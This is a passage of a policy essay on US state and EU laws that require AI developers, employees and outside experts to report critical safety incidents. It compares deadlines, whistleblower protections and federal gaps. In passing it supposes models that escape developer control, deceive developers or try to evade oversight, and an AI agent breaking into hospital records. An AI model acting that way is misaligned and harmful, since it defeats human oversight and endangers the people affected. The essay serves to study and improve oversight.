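California, New York and Illinois must each set up a channel through which any member of the public can report a critical safety incident. Officials "shall" review developers' reports but "may" review those from the public. Someone outside the company who discovered that a model had escaped its developer's control could therefore report it, but officials would not have to review the report.

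The EU gives independent experts a more formal role. It has recruited 60 of them for a scientific panel, and the European Commission lists alerting the AI Office to systemic risks among the panel's core responsibilities. However, under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel "may" issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for being a systemic-risk model. The alert must give reasons and describe the facts. The Commission can then decide whether to investigate.

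The panel has been able to issue alerts since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of the members to vote for an alert. With all 60 seats filled, an expert who noticed a danger would have to persuade 30 colleagues. This protects developers from one member's false alarm, but it slows warnings about a danger that only one member understands.

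The panel can raise an alarm before anything has gone wrong, whereas developers mostly don't have to file incident reports until a model has hurt somebody or deceived its developer. Even without an incident, large developers in the three states must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send officials summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

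Employees have more protection than other people, but it is narrow. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A covered employee is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. She may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also let her report anonymously inside the company and give her monthly updates on their response. If she sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report.

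Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at Anthropic, so he might not have been a covered employee. Even if he was, the law wouldn't have protected his posts on X, because the public is not a permitted recipient. Employees who aren't covered can use California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

Illinois copied these protections and, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, also changed its general whistleblower law to protect good-faith reports that a company has violated the new act. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists whistleblower protections among the features of all three states' laws, but New York's amending bill contains none. Employees there must rely on a general labor law, which covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. In the EU, people, including contractors,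 who report AI Act breaches they learn of through their work have been protected against retaliation since August 2026.

Independent researchers get the least protection. The states invite them to report incidents, but these laws don't protect them if a developer objects to how they found the danger.

A few rules put duties on people who didn't develop the model. The EU Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). Once those rules apply, a business that uses such a system will have to tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents. But the business also helps create the danger by using the system. Auditors in Illinois are a better exception. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor each year to describe any material failure to comply with the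 law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. However, the auditor reports to the developer, which then sends the state a redacted copy.

### Whether the laws ask more of developers that know more

Suppose Anthropic tested a rival's model and discovered a critical safety incident that the rival had missed. None of the three state laws would require Anthropic to report it, because a developer has to report only incidents that involve "its frontier models". If Anthropic had built the model, it would have to report the incident, even if it knew nothing more about it. The EU law is similar. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's introductory text, places the duty on a provider when the development or use of its model causes a serious incident.

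The developer has to act once it knows about an incident. In California, it has 15 days to report the incident after discovering it. Like the continuing-risk rule, the statutes therefore impose the duty on the developer because it created the hazard, but only once it knows about the hazard.

New York and Illinois are stricter than California, since their deadlines begin once a developer has learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. If the separate warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face attack had pointed to such an incident, a regulator could argue that the company already had enough facts to start the deadline. Under California's wording, OpenAI could more easily reply that it had not yet discovered an incident.

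A developer that knows more also has stricter disclosure duties. If it knows a danger is imminent, it must report it within hours rather than days, and the more assessments of internal risk it carries out, the more summaries it must send. This could tempt a company to assess less, but the states can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own published safety framework, which must cover risks from internal use.

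The heaviest duties, however, depend on revenue. A small company that understood its model's dangers better than anyone else would still have lighter duties than a high-revenue company that understood its own model's dangers poorly. No state requires more of a developer because the developer knows more than outsiders do, and a developer would have to file the same report about an incident that was already public knowledge.

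### The gap in US federal law

A Reuters explainer that CNA published on September 16, 2026, found no broad federal requirement for AI developers to disclose dangerous behavior or alarming new abilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. A company could discover in testing that its model tries to escape human control and have no clear duty under federal law to tell anyone.

Some general laws require disclosure after certain kinds of harm. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data, and federal laws add duties in industries such as health care and finance. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads consumers about safety, but a company that has said nothing about a danger may not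 have misled anyone.

Data-breach laws mostly put the duty to notify on the company that held the data, rather than on whoever created the hazard. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's records, the hospital may have to notify its patients even when the agent's developer has no such duty.

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to close the gap:

- One bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behavior such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill".
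- A Senate proposal would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the secretary of commerce demand evidence that they are taking precautions.
- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report AI dangers to regulators, Congress or their own managers, even if the danger broke no law.

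The reporting bill comes closest to the duty owed by someone who creates a hazard, because it would require a warning before anyone was hurt. The whistleblower bill would protect many more people than California law does, because it isn't limited to staff who work on risk.

In mid-September, all three were still proposals. Any bill that both houses have not passed by the end of the current Congress on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring's lawyers thought federal legislation unlikely in the near term and described the three state laws as a de facto national standard. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted that, a week before New York's bill became law, President Trump had signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but Congress could override all three state laws.

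### Should outside experts have a legal duty to report?

An expert who alone knows of a grave danger ought to disclose it, and the case for a legal duty begins with this moral one. Several governments now have a channel for reports, so disclosure takes little effort. The law already requires some people to report harms they didn't cause. For example, every American state requires certain professionals, such as teachers and doctors, to report suspected child abuse.

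A legal duty to report could also let experts warn a regulator despite promises of confidentiality, such as those Apollo Research made to OpenAI. A private contract generally can't excuse anyone from a report that a statute requires.

There are several objections to requiring AI experts to report dangers. It is much less clear who counts as an AI expert than who counts as a teacher, a problem Bachar also saw with a legal duty for true bystanders. Experts might also protect themselves by not looking for dangers. This would be worse than a developer doing the same, because a legislature can order a developer to test its own model but can hardly order every professor to test it. Officials could also receive thousands of trivial reports from people afraid of being punished for leaving something out.

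Expert disagreement is another problem. If Yann LeCun saw a test result that alarmed his colleagues but not him, a court would have to decide whether it should have alarmed him. Scientists would then risk punishment for an honest opinion, as the L'Aquila scientists did.

These objections are strong against a duty on every expert, but weaker against a narrow duty on outside evaluators who work inside a developer. Such evaluators are easy to identify, have agreed to look for dangers and see evidence that no other outsider can. Under American securities law, an auditor who finds that a public company has committed a serious illegal act must tell the board if the company's managers don't deal with it. The company then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission, and if it doesn't, the auditor must. An AI evaluator who discovered a grave and imminent danger could likewise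 be required to tell the developer first, and then to tell the government if the developer didn't.

Developers might respond by refusing to let evaluators in. That is a serious worry while access is voluntary, as it was at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. It would matter less in Illinois from 2028, when large developers will have to admit an auditor every year.
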